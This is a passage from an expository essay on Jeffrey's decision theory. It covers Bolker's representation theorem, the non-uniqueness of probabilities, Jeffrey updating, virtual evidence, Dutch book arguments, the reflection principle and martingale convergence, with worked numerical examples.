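Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a probability function P and a second function v such that A ≽ B exactly when v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B). The desirability of A is this ratio:

V(A) = v(A) / P(A)

The function v is a signed measure. Like a probability, it adds up over incompatible events, but it can be negative and needn't total 1. It equals desirability multiplied by probability. Since v and P both add up, any incompatible A and B satisfy the averaging equation:

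V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Every possible event must have a positive probability. If P(B) were 0, the equation would make V(A or B) equal to V(A), but the averaging axiom puts "A or B" strictly below A whenever A ≻ B.

Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that the averaging axiom doesn't lead to this equation by itself. For each number x, he considers the quantity x × P(A) − v(A), which is zero exactly when x is the desirability of A. Averaging and continuity guarantee only a family of signed measures, one for each x, that are zero under the same condition. Impartiality holds exactly when we can build the whole family from two measures, which give us P and v.

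Broome uses Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends to show why no event is a final outcome. Say the swim has a 5% chance of causing cramp, and a swimmer with cramp has a 2% chance of drowning. If drowning is worth −500 and surviving the cramp is worth 0, a swim with cramp is worth 0.02 × (−500) + 0.98 × 0 = −10. If a swim without cramp is worth 10, the swim as a whole is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.

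In the standard theory, we would look for a level of detail at which the numbers are no longer averages and call those numbers utilities. In Jeffrey's theory, surviving the cramp can also turn out better or worse, and its value of 0 is an average over those possibilities. Jeffrey's theory therefore has only one kind of value, instead of both utilities and averages of utilities.

Another advantage, unrelated to computability, is that the agent can stop the analysis at any level of detail. The calculation gives an event the same desirability however we divide up the ways it could come true, a property Joyce (2000) calls partition invariance in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*. Savage's formula is sure to work only if the states and the chosen act together settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce thinks people never face decisions described that fully, so he considers partition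 invariance essential to any theory they could apply.

### What follows from treating actions as events

If actions are events, the obvious rule is to choose the action with the highest desirability. This rule is called evidential decision theory because an action's desirability depends partly on what the action is evidence of.

Broome illustrates the trouble with a prisoner's dilemma that David Lewis devised. You and your twin each act nice or nasty. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Your twin thinks so much like you that there is, say, a 90% chance she will do whatever you do.

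Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on hers, and acting nasty gets you 2 more than acting nice if she is nice and 1 more if she is nasty. Most philosophers conclude that a self-interested person should act nasty. Causal decision theory implies the same conclusion because it counts only an action's effects.

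Broome replies that desirability measures how good an event would be, and that this isn't always a guide to action. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have reason to be pleased, but not necessarily reason to act nice. Joyce also rejects Jeffrey's theory as a rule for choosing, but argues that causal decision theory needs it as an account of rational belief and desire. So you can attach values to events without accepting the evidential rule.

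### One ranking, many sets of beliefs

Unlike Savage's axioms, Bolker's don't determine a single probability function. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d) and P′ = P × (cV + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises whenever V does. cV(A) + d must be positive for every event A, so that no probability is zero or negative. And cV(T) + d must equal 1, so that the certain event keeps probability 1. Bolker also proved that there are no other alternatives.

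Suppose rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −4, and no rain has probability 0.75 and desirability 8. The certain event is then worth 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 8 = 5. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 0.75. For rain, cV + d is 0.55, so the probability of rain becomes 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The table also divides rain into drizzle and downpour.

| Event | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rain | 0.75 | 8 | 0.8625 | 6.96 |
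| rain or no rain | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| drizzle | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| rain | 0.25 | −4 | 0.1375 | −7.27 |
| downpour | 0.10 | −10 | 0.025 | −40 |

The ranking is the same in both versions. In the second, a downpour is a quarter as likely and four times as bad, so its probability times its desirability is still −1. The new numbers also obey the averaging equation.

These changes are legitimate as long as no event has a desirability of −15 or less, because cV + d would not be positive for such an event. Much larger changes are possible if every event has a desirability between −10 and 8. The agent's preferences then fit any probability of rain between 0.1 and 1. For example, setting c = −0.3 and d = 2.5 raises it to 0.925.

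Samet and Schmeidler's numbers give a second description of Eve, in which rejection, revision and acceptance have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and values 0, 0.75 and 1. This Eve is more optimistic, but she would also get most of the satisfaction of an acceptance from a revision. Samet and Schmeidler prove that optimism and contentment of this kind always offset each other. Eve's preferences still reveal some of her beliefs, since Alice handles a third of the acceptances in both descriptions. In general, preferences determine the relative probabilities of equally desirable events, but may not determine those of events that differ in desirability.

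This is a problem for the tradition of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, which tries to derive the laws of probability from rational preference. Joyce reports that an agent whose preferences are bounded and satisfy all of Bolker's axioms can hold beliefs that break those laws. For example, it might be more confident of X than of Y and more confident of "not X" than of "not Y". If its preferences don't settle how X and Y compare in probability, none of them conflicts with these beliefs.

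### Can we recover unique beliefs?

Joyce's solution is to add axioms about belief. The agent then has a second ranking, which orders events by how confident it is in them. De Finetti's axioms require this ranking to be complete and transitive, with no event ranked below the impossible event. They also require that the order of two events stays the same when an event incompatible with both is added to each.

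In 1964 the mathematician Villegas proved that these axioms determine a unique probability function if we add two more. One is a continuity axiom. The other says that any event more likely than the impossible event has a part that is less likely than the whole but still more likely than the impossible event. *Subjective inference* (2025) shows that if we drop the requirement that no event be less likely than the impossible event, the numbers assigned to events are still unique, but some may be negative.

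Joyce also requires the confidence ranking to agree with any comparisons of confidence that the preferences settle. Once P is fixed, V is unique except for its zero and unit. For P′ to equal P, cV + d must be 1 for every event. If the agent isn't indifferent to everything, this requires c = 0 and d = 1.

One could object that this assumes what the older tradition set out to prove. Joyce answers that the tradition was wrong to expect a proof from preferences, since a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some things unlikely. Joyce adds that Savage gets uniqueness only by assuming that for any two events there are prospects whose prizes match exactly in value. There may be no plausible prospects of that kind when one event is wonderful and the other terrible.

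Unbounded desirability also restores uniqueness. If V has neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than 0 makes cV + d negative for some event. Joyce rejects this solution because he thinks the St. Petersburg game shows that rational preferences are never unbounded. Broome is more tolerant because an agent in Jeffrey's theory needn't regard that game as possible, but he says nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded. An agent with a computable utility function can't use this solution, because such functions are bounded.

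If the values of events have wide bounds, preferences determine probabilities almost as precisely as if the values were unbounded. Suppose some events in the rain example were worth 1,000 and others −1,000, with rain and no rain still averaging −4 and 8. Then c would have to lie between −1/995 and 1/1005, and the probability of rain between about 0.248 and 0.252. An observer can therefore infer an agent's beliefs almost exactly if its desires are strong, but hardly at all if they are weak. Joyce finds it absurd that the strength of people's desires should limit what they can believe, but it is less absurd for that strength to limit what an observer can infer.

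Samet and Schmeidler recover uniqueness by bringing back Savage's acts. They consider one desirability ranking for each way of assigning outcomes to states, and prove that if these rankings are consistent with one another, a single pair of probability and utility functions represents them all. But they include every assignment in which each outcome is possible, which reintroduces the kind of far-fetched act that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

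A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggests skipping the theorem, taking probabilities and desirabilities as given, and adopting the averaging equation as an axiom. We lose nothing by doing this if we only want to describe how an agent's beliefs and values should fit together.

### Does every event have finer parts?

Atomlessness looks unrealistic because it requires infinitely many events, each more specific than the last, while a person deciding whether to take an umbrella considers only a few. A philosophical objection is that if there are complete possible worlds, the process of adding detail ends with them, and Broome grants that they are plausible candidates for final outcomes.

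The averaging equation doesn't need the assumption of atomlessness. It holds for the walker's four worlds, and Demski doubts that Jeffrey was philosophically committed to atomlessness. Bolker needs the assumption to derive numbers from a ranking. With only three worlds, for instance, the impartiality axiom rules nothing out, because once we have chosen A, B and C there is no other event D to test. Savage's theorem relies on a similar assumption, that one can divide the states into events too small to affect a given preference.

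We can also satisfy atomlessness artificially by giving the walker an endless series of fair coin tosses to think about, none of which matters to anyone. "Rain, umbrella taken" then splits into a version where the first toss lands heads and one where it lands tails, each half as probable as the original and just as desirable. The second toss splits those again, and so on. If we leave out events of probability zero, the enlarged algebra has no atoms, and the walker's preferences about rain and umbrellas are unchanged.

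No real walker has all these extra attitudes. Joyce suggests reading the belief axioms as requirements of "coherent extendibility", which means it must be possible to extend a person's actual attitudes into a full set that obeys the axioms. The same reading makes atomlessness much less demanding.

For the belief ranking, we can even allow some atoms. According to *Foundation for probabilistic beliefs* (2019), the probabilities are still unique if, for each atom, there are enough less likely events. Three separate groups of these events are enough if each group as a whole is at least as likely as the atom.

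Completeness of preference is harder to defend. Jeffrey and Bolker keep it, so their agent must be able to compare any two possible events, however unrelated. But an agent can value events without satisfying this axiom. The philosopher Richard Bradley has studied agents that value propositions, as Jeffrey's do, but have incomplete attitudes.

### Rebuilding worlds from events

If the values of events always came from a hidden function on worlds, Jeffrey's theory might be only a new notation for the old one. Bolker remarks that in the standard case, where events are sets of worlds, utility is the Radon–Nikodym derivative of v with respect to P. Samet and Schmeidler note that Bolker's algebra corresponds to an ordinary space of states if we ignore sets of probability zero. The derivation below combines these two remarks using textbook theorems, and does not appear in either source.

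1. By Stone's representation theorem, the events of any Boolean algebra correspond to sets of points. Each point is a maximal consistent story, which includes either A or "not A" for every event A and never includes finitely many events that rule each other out.
2. An infinite "or" may correspond to slightly more points than its parts do. The Loomis–Sikorski theorem lets us ignore the difference, provided we treat sets of points as the same event when they differ only by a negligible set.
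3. Give each set of points the P and v of its event. A set with probability zero corresponds to the impossible event, so its v is zero too.
4. Under that condition, the Radon–Nikodym theorem says there is a function u on the points whose integral over A, weighted by probability, is v(A). Dividing by P(A) shows that V(A) is the conditional expectation of u given A.

Every agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms ranks events as if it had a utility function on some space of points, so any pattern of preference that Jeffrey's theory allows is also allowed by a utility function on worlds.

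However, the rebuilt function's value is not fixed at any single point. Suppose the points are the numbers from 0 to 1, the probability of a set is its length, and its desirability is the average of the numbers in it. The event "between 0 and 0.5" is then worth 0.25, and u(x) = x fits every event. A function that equals x everywhere except at 0.3, where it equals a million, fits just as well, because a single point has no length and so never affects an average. The agent therefore has no attitude to exactly 0.3, though it can value a small interval around it.

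This is a loss if exact worlds matter. Another commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* observes that events of probability zero can happen. A physical constant may have probability zero of taking any particular value and still has to take one, but Jeffrey's agent can only consider ranges of values.

The function also depends on which description of the agent we start from. If we begin with P′ and V′, the same steps produce (au + b) / (cu + d) instead of u. Without some independent fact about the agent's beliefs, we can't tell from its preferences which function is its utility.

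The points contain only the distinctions that the agent's events already make, so they don't have to be physical configurations of the universe either. If an agent thinks about beauty and never about particles, its points don't describe particles. The theorems guarantee that u exists, but not that a program can compute it.

Without Bolker's continuity axiom, an agent can also give probability to stranger points. Consider an algebra that contains "the agent presses the button on day n" for every n, and also "the agent eventually presses the button". At one of Stone's points, the agent eventually presses the button, but not on any particular day. No finite set of these claims is contradictory, so the point counts as consistent. Bolker's continuity axiom gives such points probability zero. An agent that stays certain of an eventual press, however many days pass without one, puts its confidence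 in them.

The mathematics therefore supports reductive utility's second claim only in the weak sense that there is always some function on some points. It gives no reason to think that the points are physical, that the function is computable, or that the agent uses it. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. He doesn't think those expectations would obey Bolker's axioms.

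## How can beliefs change without certain evidence?

Jeffrey also rejected the standard account of learning, conditionalization, in which an agent becomes certain of some event and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), he objects that the senses are not "telegraph lines" carrying sentences from the world for us to condition on. He thinks we often can't formulate any sentence that captures what we have just learned.

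The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that probable beliefs must rest on something certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, Jeffrey later showed how they can rest on evidence that is itself uncertain. Jeffrey called his view radical probabilism.

### Five assumptions behind conditionalization

Demski breaks the standard account into five assumptions:

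1. Change: a rational agent can have different beliefs at different times.
2. Coherence: at any one time, its beliefs obey the probability axioms.
3. Empiricism: it changes its beliefs only because it observes that some event is true.
4. Certainty of perception: once it has observed an event, it gives that event probability 1.
5. Rigidity: observing E doesn't change the probability of anything else given E.

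Let P be the agent's probabilities before it observes E, and P′ its probabilities afterwards. For any event A, conditionalization follows in four steps:

1. By coherence, P′(A) = P′(A and E) + P′(A and not E).
2. By certainty of perception, P′(E) = 1, so the last term is 0. Dividing what remains by P′(E) changes nothing, so P′(A) = P′(A | E).
3. By rigidity, P′(A | E) = P(A | E). Therefore P′(A) = P(A | E), which is conditionalization.
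4. By empiricism, the agent never changes its beliefs in any other way.

Step 2 also uses the ratio formula, the usual definition of conditional probability. Demski doesn't list it as an assumption, but he expects most readers to take it for granted.

Jeffrey keeps the first two assumptions and denies that rationality requires the other three. An agent may still conditionalize when it learns something for certain, but it may also change its mind after thinking longer. Almost any single change is permissible, except raising a probability from 0.

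### The cloth in a dim room

Jeffrey's best-known rule keeps rigidity but doesn't require perception to make you certain of anything. In the accompanying example, retold in *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018), you glimpse a tablecloth in poor light and come to think it is green with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4. You don't infer these numbers from anything you are certain of.

Suppose that before the glimpse you gave green 0.3 and blue 0.7. You also believe that 80% of the green cloths in the house are cotton and 30% of the blue ones are, and that the rest are linen. Jeffrey updating gives the new probability of any event A as

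P′(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) qᵢ

where exactly one of the events Eᵢ is true and qᵢ is the new probability of Eᵢ. The probability that the cloth is cotton was 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. It is now 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

| Cloth | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| green cotton | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| green linen | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| blue cotton | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| blue linen | 0.49 | 0.28 |

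Cotton still makes up 80% of the probability assigned to green and 30% of the probability assigned to blue, as rigidity requires. If the glimpse had made you certain of green, the rule would have reduced to conditionalization.

Virtual evidence, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended and Jeffrey also came to favour, gives the same table. We state how strongly the glimpse favours green over blue, rather than what the final probabilities should be. Here the ratio is 7 to 2, as if the cloth would be 3.5 times as likely to look that way if it were green as if it were blue. We multiply the green rows by 7 and the blue rows by 2, which gives totals of 2.1 and 1.4. We then divide every row by 3.5 so that the probabilities add up to 1, and green again has a probability of 0.6.

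The two methods give different results for someone who started with other beliefs. If your confidence that the cloth was green had been 0.8, moving to 0.6 would have lowered it even though the glimpse favoured green. Applying the 7-to-2 ratio would have raised it to 0.93.

### Why order can matter

Suppose you also touch the cloth, and it feels like cotton. If you touch it after looking, your probability for cotton goes from 0.60 to 0.80, which multiplies the odds by a ratio of 8 to 3. The table compares two ways of treating these experiences. One always sets the probability of green to 0.6 after the look and the probability of cotton to 0.8 after the touch. The other multiplies the current odds by the ratio for each experience.

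| Method | Order | Final probability of green | Final probability of cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set new probabilities | look, then touch | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Set new probabilities | touch, then look | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Multiply by ratios | look, then touch | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Multiply by ratios | touch, then look | 0.70 | 0.80 |

When each experience sets new probabilities, the last one overrides the earlier ones. For example, looking at a cloth might set the probability that it is green to 0.6. Feeling cotton makes green more likely, because green cloths are more often cotton. If you look first, feeling cotton then raises the probability to 0.7, but if you touch first, looking resets it to 0.6. Updating by multiplication avoids this problem because the order of the factors doesn't matter.

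Ratios also make it easier to combine opinions. In an example of Demski's, two of your friends, a metallurgist and an anthropologist, examine an artefact that may have been made by aliens. The metallurgist's tests favour a terrestrial origin by 4 to 1, and the anthropologist's study of the style favours an alien one by 2 to 1. Together they favour a terrestrial origin by 2 to 1, so if your odds for a terrestrial origin were 3 to 1, they become 6 to 1. You don't have to understand the tests or know what your friends believed beforehand, but you do have to judge that the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other and of your own reasons.

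### Changes that aren't rigid

Jeffrey updating changes the probability of green and leaves the probability of cotton given green alone. An agent may need to do the opposite. McNamara (2024) presents a rule for this by Richard Bradley, called Adams conditionalization. If the probability of C given A changes, the new probability of any event X is

P′(X) = P(A and C and X) × P′(C | A) / P(C | A) + P(A and not C and X) × P′(not C | A) / P(not C | A) + P(not A and X)

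Suppose that before you see the cloth, a shopkeeper persuades you that 90% of the green cloths are cotton, not 80%. The probability of green cotton rises from 0.24 to 0.27, and that of green linen falls from 0.06 to 0.03. The blue rows don't change. The probability of green is still 0.3, but the probability of cotton rises from 0.45 to 0.48.

This is also a Jeffrey update if we divide the possibilities into green cotton, green linen and blue. Any change that doesn't raise a probability from 0 is a Jeffrey update on a fine enough division, and we can also write it as virtual evidence. So neither method rules out much unless something else determines which events the experience affects directly.

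Rigidity can fail even when the agent becomes certain of E. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that learning that E is true sometimes changes our view of how it is true. For example, the way you learn that someone in the family bought the cloth might make you suspect your sister in particular. A defender of conditionalization can reply that you learned more than E, but this requires an event that describes the extra information, and Jeffrey doubts that there always is one.

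### The Dutch book for conditionalization

Lewis and Teller's Dutch book seems to show that such freedom is irrational. In the earlier example of S and T, the bookie sold the agent a ticket on T. He also bought a bet on S from the agent, with the deal off if T was false, and the agent later bought the bet back at a higher price. The same two deals work whenever an agent's probability for S given T is p but it plans to move to a different probability r if it learns T. If the ticket on T pays the gap d between p and r, the agent loses the ticket's price, d × P(T), whether or not T is true. When r is lower than p, the bookie sells the bet on S instead of buying it.

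If an agent has a complete list of the things it might learn and a planned response to each, a bookie can exploit it in this way wherever its plan departs from conditionalization. But the bookie has to write the bets before the agent learns anything, so he can't offer a bet on T if nobody has thought of T yet. And if the agent will become more confident of T without becoming certain, there may be no moment at which he can settle the first ticket and call off or complete the second deal.

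The bookie also has to know r. In the earlier example, p was 0.5, r was 0.6 and the agent lost 2 cents. Suppose instead that the agent might end up at either 0.6 or 0.4 after learning T, and nobody can tell which. If it ends up at 0.4, it gains 8 cents on the first ticket and another 10 cents by buying back for 40 cents a bet it sold for 50, for a total gain of 18 cents. The bookie could refuse to sell the bet back, but then he is gambling on S.

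A bookie who could predict the agent's change of mind when the agent couldn't could make money, but only by knowing something the agent doesn't, so the agent's loss isn't a sign of irrationality. Demski concludes that the argument applies to agents who know how they will update. They should conditionalize if their evidence will be certain, and otherwise their updates should at least be rigid.

An agent may be unable to predict its future beliefs even if its designer has to give it a formula for updating them. Working out what the formula implies may take a long calculation, and there may be no quicker way to predict the answer. Logical induction is a method for agents in this position.

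The argument also assumes that the agent never becomes certain of T by mistake. Suppose that in the earlier example T is false, but the agent becomes certain of it. The agent then pays 60 cents for a ticket on S, although the original deal is off. If S is true, it finishes 38 cents ahead. Rescorla (2016) argues that Bayesian decision theory needs a version of conditionalization that allows the agent to condition on a false proposition.

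### Isn't the experience itself certain?

The most natural objection to Jeffrey is that after the glimpse you are certain you had that experience, so you could condition on having had it and get your 0.6 for green.

In Demski's imaginary dialogue, Jeffrey asks what this certain proposition is. "I had some experience" may be certain, but it doesn't explain why green became more likely than blue. A description of the light on your retina might explain it, but you know almost nothing about that light. There is also no obvious later stage at which the signal becomes definite, because every step of processing in the retina and brain is noisy.

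But giving up such propositions leaves open where the new probabilities come from, a question Rudolf Carnap put to Jeffrey in a 1957 letter. Schwarz reports that Jeffrey never answered it and that nobody else has found a plausible answer. Without one, Jeffrey's rule gives little guidance on how to learn from experience. A chemist who dips a litmus strip into a solution, for example, isn't free to adopt whatever new probabilities she likes in response to its colour.

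Schwarz shows the difficulty with an example in which you look at the cloth twice. If the second look is from the same place and in the same light, it should hardly change your mind. Setting green to 0.6 again gives the right result, but multiplying the odds of green by 7 to 2 again would raise its probability to 0.84. If the second look is from a new angle and just as inconclusive, it should count for more, so setting green to 0.6 again is wrong. Your probabilities for the colour don't show which kind of look you have already had.

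### Does a machine have to start from something definite?

An engineer might add that any device receives a definite signal from its sensors. Even if a camera is unreliable, the device can condition on the exact bits it receives and reason about the camera's faults.

Schwarz develops this thought with a robot that looks for mushrooms. Different scenes can produce the same signal in its light sensors, since a red cube under white light may look like a white cube under red light. So the robot shouldn't treat a signal as proof of any one scene. It needs a model of how likely each signal is in each scene, and it can then condition on the signal it gets. The robot doesn't have to know any electronics, because its signals can be bare tags, such as "A" or "B". Schwarz calls the propositions that the robot becomes certain of "imaginary", because they needn't describe anything in the world.

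In the cloth example, suppose tag A has probability 0.7 when the cloth is green and 0.2 when it is blue. Conditioning on A then raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6. If the robot expects a second look from the same angle to produce the same tag whatever the colour, seeing A again favours neither colour, and the probability of green stays at 0.6. For a second look from a new angle, the robot can use different probabilities for the tags.

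This is a good answer to Carnap's question for agents that can have such a model, and Demski concedes that Jeffrey doesn't show how to build a system without a boundary. But the model must cover everything that could affect the signal, and the standard guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn well assume the truth is among its hypotheses.

Beliefs can also change without input from a sensor. Someone who spends an afternoon on a proof may become more confident of a theorem without receiving any new signal. This is Demski's main reason for wanting a theory like Jeffrey's, and he is surprised that Jeffrey arrived at his without it. Conditioning wouldn't tell us what to believe in this case. Even if we added a proposition to condition on, such as "my thinking favoured the theorem by 3 to 1", we would have to finish the thinking before we knew which proposition to add.

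### Doubts about the light

Jonathan Weisberg raised a different problem in 2009. Suppose the bulb in the room might be green, which would make any cloth look green. You give this a probability of 0.1, and at first you treat it as independent of the cloth's colour. After the glimpse, the bulb's colour should matter a great deal to what you believe about the cloth, because if you then discover that the bulb is green, you should disregard what you saw.

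Jeffrey updating on the cloth's colour can't produce this result. Rigidity keeps the probability of a green bulb at 0.1 whether the cloth is green or blue. The bulb and the cloth therefore remain independent, so learning whether the bulb is green doesn't change how confident the glimpse made you that the cloth is green.

Suppose that in normal light, the cloth would look as it did with probability 0.7 if it were green and 0.2 if it were blue. Suppose also that under a green bulb, it would look that way with probability 0.9, whatever its colour.

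| Cloth and bulb | Before | Chance of looking this way | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| green cloth, normal bulb | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.467 |
| blue cloth, normal bulb | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.311 |
| green cloth, green bulb | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.067 |
| blue cloth, green bulb | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.156 |

The glimpse raises the probability of a green cloth from 0.3 to 0.53, and that of a green bulb from 0.1 to 0.22. If you then learn that the bulb is green, your probability for a green cloth goes back to 0.3. If you had updated on the cloth's colour alone, it would have stayed at 0.53.

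The last column is itself a Jeffrey update, on four possibilities instead of two. So the rule can represent the right answer as long as we don't insist that the glimpse directly affects only the colour. Franz Huber calls Weisberg's paradox a false alarm for anyone who conditionalizes properly. Brian Miller considers a case in which a colleague may have slipped him a drug that distorts colours. He replies that conditionalization is only part of the Bayesian account of perception. Another part determines what the experience supports, and that part needn't preserve independence.

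These replies keep the formula intact but make Carnap's question harder, because we now need new probabilities for every combination of cloth and bulb, and then for every combination with drugs, tinted glasses and colour blindness. Jason Konek similarly objects that Jeffrey's rule gives background beliefs too little influence on what someone learns from an experience, and lets later discoveries do too little to undercut what she learned. Someone who had never thought of green bulbs has no probabilities for the combinations that include them. When she thinks of them, she has to revise her beliefs in a way she didn't plan, which radical probabilism permits but doesn't explain.

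### Imperfect sensitivity

Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell proposed in 2023 to do without the notion of evidence. Schwarz explains in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence* that conditionalization assumes an agent responds perfectly to some feature of the world, updating on E whenever E is true and never when E is false. Real agents don't respond perfectly, so Isaacs and Russell look for the plan that would make an agent's beliefs most accurate, on average, given how unreliably the agent responds.

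In one of their cases, you always recognise your friend when she walks in, but you sometimes mistake a stranger for her. If a friend and a stranger are equally likely, and you mistake half of the strangers for her, you will think you see your friend three quarters of the time, and you will be right in two thirds of those instances. The best plan is to give "my friend" a probability of 2/3 when you seem to recognise her and 0 when you don't.

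Some philosophers think that when your friend is really there, your evidence is that she is there, and that when a stranger comes in, your evidence is neutral. If you plan to conditionalize on this evidence, you will be certain she is there whenever you seem to recognise her, and your probability will stay at 1/2 otherwise. We can measure inaccuracy as the squared difference between your probability and the truth, which is 1 if she is there and 0 if she isn't. The average inaccuracy is about 0.31 for this plan and 0.17 for the best one.

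The result supports Jeffrey in that the best response to seeing a friend can be to remain uncertain that it is her. But conditioning on "I seem to recognise her" also gives 2/3, so an agent that can represent its own reactions doesn't need a new rule.

Isaacs and Russell get more general results by supposing that an agent guesses which world is actual and applies an updating rule to its guess. Schwarz finds this artificial, since conditionalizing doesn't seem to involve guessing, and he thinks their proofs depend on implausible restrictions. He admits that he has no formal account of which updates are available to an agent with imperfect sensors.

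### Evidence and prediction as one kind of thing

In 2025 Demski proposed dropping the sharp distinction between predictions, which we usually think of as coming from the agent, and evidence, which we usually think of as coming from the world. He compares beliefs to prices in a betting market, where a ticket pays $1 if some claim is true. When the judge of the market declares the claim true, the price goes to $1. We can think of the judge as one more trader, who has unlimited money and will buy any number of tickets at that price. Uncertain evidence acts on a belief like a trader who has less money, or who is willing to pay only 70 cents, and so moves the price only part of the way to $1.

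Every trade can be both a prediction and evidence about earlier trades. If Alice buys a ticket at 40 cents, she is predicting that the price will rise, and her purchase is also some evidence that earlier prices were too low. If she later sells to Bob at 60 cents, the sale is evidence that her prediction was good. Demski calls anything with this double role a judgement. His example is a philosophical intuition, which we use to test theories but also give up if enough else counts against it.

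The picture fits Jeffrey's view better than a list of observations does, because it allows everything in it to be revised. But it doesn't answer Carnap's question, because someone still has to decide how much money each trader gets. Demski grants that when we treat one trader as the source of truth, it is because we already trust it.

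## What keeps free updating coherent, and what becomes of utility?

Jeffrey allows almost any single change of belief. But you also have opinions about what you will believe later, and those have to fit what you believe now. Suppose you give rain on Sunday a probability of 0.6. You expect to be at either 0.7 or 0.3 tomorrow, with equal chances, so you expect tomorrow's probability to be 0.5 on average. A bookie can profit from this:

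1. He sells you, for 60 cents, a ticket worth $1 if it rains on Sunday.
2. He buys from you, for 50 cents, a promise to pay him tomorrow's probability in dollars, which will be 70 cents or 30 cents.
3. Tomorrow he collects on the promise and spends the money on buying the ticket back at your new price.

The payments in step 3 cancel, so you lose 10 cents whatever you come to believe. If you expected your probability to rise on average, he would reverse the trades. You are safe from him only if today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's:

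P_today(A) = E_today[P_tomorrow(A)]

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. An agent that plans to conditionalize has the property automatically, but for one that updates freely it is a separate requirement. Unlike Lewis and Teller's bookie, this one needs to know only what you now expect, not how you will change your mind.

Demski adds that free updates should agree with conditionalization on average. Suppose your probability for S given T is 0.5, and you will certainly find out whether T is true. If learning T is equally likely to move your probability for S to 0.6 or 0.4, the average is still 0.5. If you expected it to move to 0.6 every time, you would be vulnerable to Lewis and Teller's Dutch book. Demski doesn't prove this rule and thinks it may need further conditions.

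### Trusting your future beliefs

Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition in 1984, the reflection principle:

P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r

If you learn that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 0.7, you should give it 0.7 now. Averaging over the possible values of tomorrow's probability gives the martingale condition, which says that your current probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's.

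The martingale condition doesn't imply reflection. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 and is sure it will soon work out whether the sentence is true. It is also sure that it will then move its probability to 0 if the sentence is true and to 1 if it is false. Its expected future probability is 0.5, as the martingale condition requires, but it doesn't trust its future beliefs at all.

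A bookie can exploit this agent with Lewis and Teller's bets by letting T be "tomorrow I will be at 1". The agent pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if T is true. Since it thinks the sentence is certainly false given T, it also gives away a ticket on the sentence for nothing, in a deal that is cancelled if T is false. If T is true, it buys that second ticket back tomorrow for $1. It loses 50 cents either way.

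Yet you shouldn't always obey the principle. Before a night of heavy drinking, you may expect to be 95% confident at midnight that you are fit to drive, but that is no reason to be 95% confident now that you will be. The same goes for a drug that will convince you that you can fly, or for someone tampering with your brain. The bookie can still take your money, but the later belief is the mistake, and adopting it early would only make things worse.

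Demski concludes that a radical probabilist trusts a process of reasoning, not whatever she happens to believe next. If she takes a pill that rearranges her beliefs, she has interrupted that process. He admits that the axioms don't imply this reading, and that we have no specification of our own thinking clear enough to distinguish a legitimate continuation from a disruption. Without such a specification, reflection is a weak constraint, because an agent can excuse any violation by calling the expected change a disruption.

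### Do beliefs have to settle down?

Demski also argues that an agent must not keep changing its mind forever. Suppose its probability for some claim keeps falling below 0.4 and then rising above 0.6. A bookie can buy a ticket from the agent that pays $1 if the claim is true, each time the price is below 40 cents, and sell it back above 60, earning at least 20 cents a round. The price may never recover after his last purchase, but his total loss can't exceed 40 cents.

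Brian Skyrms and Sandy Zabell derived convergence differently, using martingales. The agent expects the bookie to earn nothing on average by trading at the agent's prices. After N completed rounds, the bookie's profit is at least 0.2N − 0.4, so the agent must expect at most two of these swings on average, however long it goes on thinking. The martingale convergence theorem extends this to swings of every size, and implies that the agent must be certain its probability will converge. The theorem usually assumes countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected, and Zabell considered agents who also reject it.

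This guarantee holds only according to the agent's own probabilities. In an example of Demski's, a Bayesian thinks a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the two-thirds hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves that hypothesis's probability from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, so the probability never converges.

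This Bayesian satisfies the martingale condition. Before the first toss, it was certain that its beliefs would converge because it was certain the coin wasn't fair. Skyrms's and Zabell's results therefore don't give the radical probabilist an advantage over someone who conditionalizes. To fault the endless swings in this example, we have to accept that being exploitable by a bookie who takes a small risk is a legitimate objection.

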